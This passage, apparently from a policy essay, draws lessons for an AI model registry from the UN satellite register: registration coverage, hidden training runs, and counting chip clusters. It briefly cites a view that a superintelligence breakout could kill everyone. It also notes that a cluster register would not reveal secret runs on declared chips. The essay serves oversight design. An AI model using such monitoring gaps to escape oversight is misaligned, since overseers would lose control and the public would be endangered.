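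An AI registry should therefore record a model's origin and its use separately. The developer would register the model once, state whether the weights were public and name any company that had received them. Any operator of a large service built on the model would file its own entry. Small private copies would still go unregistered, but they have to run on chips, and large collections of chips are easier to find than files.

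### How much high coverage would be worth

The 2018 study found 94.6% coverage, which is good evidence that governments will fill in a register without penalties. An AI registry might do as well for released models, since a few companies make the largest ones and already publicise them. But with so few companies, one uncooperative company could lower coverage sharply, as slow American filing for Starlink probably did at the UN.

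The space register's record does not show whether developers would register models they keep secret. Governments registered satellites that others could already see, and reminders to register work only if someone knows what is missing. Existing AI rules do not fill this gap, because the EU's rule, unlike the UN register, carries fines and has hardly any record yet.

Whether a few hidden cases matter depends on the registry's purpose. Probable concealment accounted for about one in 420 payloads in the 2018 study. That rate would be excellent for a registry meant to tell the public who is responsible for commercial models. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a superintelligence they believe could kill everyone, and they write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". For them, a registry that missed one run in 420 could fail completely, and somebody would probably have hidden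 the missing run deliberately.

Registration can still help against concealment. Hadfield and colleagues expected that the developers who complied would mostly be harmless, and thought that evasion would itself be a warning sign. Evasion can serve as a warning only if somebody can detect it, but where they can, good coverage helps them. An undeclared cluster, like an unregistered satellite, is suspicious only if governments normally declare all of theirs. Good coverage also lets inspectors spend less time on the data centres they know about and more on searching for others.

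That is a reason to register large chip clusters first, since they can be counted independently, and to set a fixed date for each update. Governments could start before agreeing on any limit to training. The draft treaty's precedents include agreements in which states first declared what they had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, with its inventories of warships. A register of chip clusters would not reveal a secret training run on declared chips, so a treaty that depended on finding every dangerous run would still need inspectors inside the data centres.
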